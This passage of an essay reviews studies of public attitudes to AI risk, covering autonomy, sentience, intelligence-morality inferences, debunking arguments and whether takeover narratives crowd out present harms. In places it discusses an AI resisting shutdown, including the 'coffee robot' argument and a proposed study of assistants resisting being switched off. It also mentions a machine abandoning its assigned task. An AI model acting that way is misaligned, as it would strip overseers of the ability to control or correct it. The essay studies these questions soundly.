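| Experiment | People | Effect of autonomy on perceived harm | Effect of sentience on perceived harm |
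|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | Raised it (d = 0.28) | Not varied |
| 2 | 256 | Not varied | Raised it (d = 0.32) |
| 3 | 741 | Raised it (d about 0.24) | No clear effect |
| 4 | 1,451 | Raised it (d about 0.11) | No clear effect |

The values for the last two experiments are approximate conversions from the published statistics. Sentience increased perceived harm only when the description did not specify whether the AI was autonomous. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that people in the second experiment were worried because a sentient machine also seemed autonomous. Their further analyses of the fourth experiment offer some support for this, but they also note that the third experiment took place after ChatGPT had changed news coverage of AI.

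People also inferred less about one capacity from the other once they had information about both. The effect of autonomy on perceived sentience fell from a d of 1.30 to about 0.25, and the effect of sentience on perceived autonomy fell from 1.64 to a little over 0.4. People who know little about a machine apparently assume that its mental abilities occur together, as they usually do, but they mostly accept being told that it has one without another. This fits poorly with Berent's expectation that people will bend reality to fit their assumptions.

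A meta-analysis of all four experiments found that sentience had a larger average effect (0.90) than autonomy (0.70). But these averages combine ratings of Corion's mind, opinions about how people should treat AI, and judgments of harm. Sentience mostly changed the ratings of mind, so its larger average does not show that people find sentient machines more frightening. In the two crossed experiments, describing Corion as sentient greatly increased how much of a mind people thought it had but did not make AI seem more harmful. These results give little support to the last step in Berent's argument, that seeing a mind in a machine leads people to fear it.

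The effect of autonomy is not necessarily a distortion. A machine that turns itself on and drops its assigned task is harder to control than one that waits for instructions, so it is sensible to think it might do more harm. Concluding from one imaginary assistant that AI in general is more dangerous is harder to justify. Whatever its effect on worry, autonomy did not increase support for banning advanced AI in any of the experiments.

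Pauketat and colleagues did not vary whether Corion was alive. Participants in one of their pilot studies associated sentience with life, among other things, so the sentient Corion may also have seemed more alive. To test whether aliveness matters, researchers could describe two assistants that behave identically, one running on silicon and the other on living nerve cells, and ask people how likely each is to resist being switched off. If people rated the living one much more likely to resist, they would be treating life as a sign of a will to survive.

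### Whether people expect a clever machine to be good

Berent thinks that people become afraid when they attribute a mind to a machine, but they may also become more trusting. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) ran nine studies with 3,895 people, mostly British, to test whether they think a more intelligent machine is also more moral. That inference is invalid if the orthogonality thesis is true.

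In one study, participants first read that an AI called OmegaAI had very low intelligence, then that a breakthrough had made it superhumanly intelligent. The text did not mention its values. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average rating of its morality rose from 2.43 to 3.54. Other participants read about a man called Tom who took a pill that had the same effect, and his rating rose only from 3.99 to 4.22. Myers and Everett suggest that people expect a human to have moral feelings without reasoning, whereas a machine would have to work out what is right. OmegaAI also started much lower than Tom, so it had more room to improve.

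Calling an AI "moral" can mean that it understands morality or that it cares about it. A con man may understand that his victims will suffer without caring, and a more intelligent machine might similarly understand human morality better without caring about it. Later studies therefore measured moral competence, such as predicting which actions will have bad results, separately from moral motivation, such as wanting to help people and avoid harm. Their instructions also defined intelligence as only the ability to achieve whatever goal the AI was working towards. Participants still thought the more intelligent AI would be more motivated to do good. In one study, they rated its moral motivation 4.03 on average, compared with 2.77 for the less intelligent AI.

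Participants in the five main studies also judged how trustworthy and how dangerous the AI would be. The table shows average ratings from 1 to 7, except for the last two studies, where it shows values of d.

| Study | What people read or rated | Trust in the AI | Danger from the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | An AI of low or high intelligence | 2.70 and 4.29 | 4.38 and 4.39 |
| 1b | One AI before and after a breakthrough | 2.49, then 4.29 | 4.49, then 4.51 |
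| 2a | An AI with low or high ability to reach its goals | 2.51 and 4.48 | 4.60 and 4.49 |
| 2b | One AI before and after a gain in that ability | Rose (d = 1.05) | Fell slightly (d = 0.17) |
| 3 | How much such a gain would change the AI | Expected to rise (d = 0.78) | Expected to rise (d = 0.46) |

Greater intelligence made the AI seem more trustworthy every time. Its effect on perceived danger was inconsistent, and the evidence for the small fall in Study 2b is weak. Myers and Everett think two effects partly cancel out, because a more capable machine could do more harm but people also expect it to be kinder. Study 3 gives this explanation some support, since participants who expected a larger increase in moral motivation tended to expect a smaller increase in danger. But an explanation with two opposing effects can fit almost any result unless researchers measure each effect separately.

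Two of the pilot studies show how much ratings of danger depend on what participants read about the AI. In the first, some participants read that experts expected AI to surpass humans at a wide variety of tasks, possibly very soon, while others read that AI would not match human intelligence in the foreseeable future. The first group rated the danger at 5.08 and the second at 4.05. In the other pilot, some participants read that OmegaAI had designed a promising vaccine in minutes, while others read that its suggestions made no biological sense. Participants rated the more intelligent AI as slightly less dangerous (4.07, against 4.39), although the evidence for a difference was again weak.

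One likely reason is that the first pilot described machines overtaking people in general, while the second described a single machine that helped cure a disease. Myers and Everett accept that the vaccine story mixed up intelligence with doing good, and they used more neutral descriptions afterwards. Another possible reason is that the unintelligent AI in the vaccine story was itself alarming, because it proposed proteins that do not exist.

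The same idea may help to explain the main studies, where the AI with very low intelligence got danger ratings of about 4.4 to 4.6. In two other pilots, an AI roughly comparable to today's chatbots got about 4, and a superintelligent version got more than 4.8. People may therefore worry both about machines that are too stupid to be safe and about machines that are too clever to control. If so, comparing a very stupid AI with a very clever one would hide both worries. This evidence is only suggestive, because the main studies and the pilots used different participants and descriptions.

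Myers and Everett call the inference from intelligence to morality a "moral illusion", but their results are less worrying than that phrase makes them sound. In the studies that asked about morality as a whole, people thought the highly intelligent AI would be less moral than an average person. Some may have given the unintelligent AI a low rating because they thought it too simple to have any morals. The inference is also roughly accurate at present, since more capable models tend to agree better with human moral judgments. The danger is that people will credit this agreement to intelligence, whereas Myers and Everett attribute it to expensive safety training. Companies may neglect that training if the public thinks that intelligent machines become good by themselves.

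### Debunking the fear and the reassurance

A debunking argument is an argument that a belief is unsupported because its cause has nothing to do with its truth. Suppose a woman suspects her neighbour of theft only because she dreamt about it. When she realises this, she should drop the suspicion, but she has not learned that he is honest. If she then finds her missing bicycle in his garage, it no longer matters how the suspicion began.

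Berent treats the fear of AI like the woman's dream. If people feel that anything that thinks must also want things, they will expect any intelligent machine, even a harmless one, to have ambitions of its own. Their fear would then not be evidence of danger. Berent accepts that her argument does not prove a robot rebellion impossible.

But these intuitions could also make people underestimate the risk. If people feel that only living things can want anything, they will expect a lifeless machine to be harmless even when it is dangerous. There is some evidence that people feel this way. The American adults who rated language models in 2025 tended to group having desires with getting hungry and tired, and to think the models capable of none of these. Boudry's claim that language models have no wants of their own probably convinces many readers partly because they are thinking of a lifeless object.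 Nobody has yet measured how much this feeling lowers people's estimates of risk.

Anyone who dismisses Bostrom's worries because people have always feared golems should also let others dismiss Jaeger's reassurance because people have always thought of machines as dead matter. Both dismissals are unfair because Bostrom and Jaeger give reasons, and the origin of their readers' feelings does not affect whether those reasons are good.

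The coffee robot is the clearest example, because none of the four premises that give it a reason to prevent its shutdown involves life or feeling. Someone who has never been uneasy about robots can check the arithmetic and get the same answer. Similarly, if an engineer who is terrified of heights calculates that a bridge will collapse, her colleagues should check her figures before they cross it.

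Intuitions can still affect which premises people accept. People who feel that anything that thinks must want something may assume without evidence that a language model has an unconditional goal, while people who feel that lifeless things can't want anything may never check whether it has one. A debunking argument is useful here as a warning to both groups that they haven't checked the evidence. Tests of what models do when someone tries to stop them are a better guide than either intuition.

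### Whether fear of takeover crowds out other worries

Berent wanted people to control their fear because she thought AI posed real dangers to privacy, security, democracy and the economy, which people might ignore if they concentrated on improbable scenarios. Others have made the same complaint, including a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and criticises this complaint.

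Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten all the headlines in the style of the New York Times so that tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

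The headlines about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If Berent is right about crowding out, the same headlines should have made people less concerned about present harms. In the first experiment, they instead slightly increased how capable people thought AI was of causing such harms. In the second, people who read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which is the best evidence for crowding out in these experiments. But that result narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and in the third and largest experiment the estimated effect was slightly positive.

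People thought present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses were more likely than an existential catastrophe, whatever they had read. This also counts against Berent's view that the public is preoccupied with robot rebellion, although many people worry about both kinds of harm. Pauketat and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 48 per cent of American adults agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction.

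Hoes and Gilardi therefore give good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make readers care less about present harms. They collected it in 2024 and measured opinions immediately after people read the headlines, so years of such coverage might have a different effect. Their main measures also let participants rate every risk highly, so worrying more about one did not require worrying less about another. But money and time are more limited, and a parliamentary committee that spends a month on superintelligence has less time for deepfakes, even if its members are equally worried about both.
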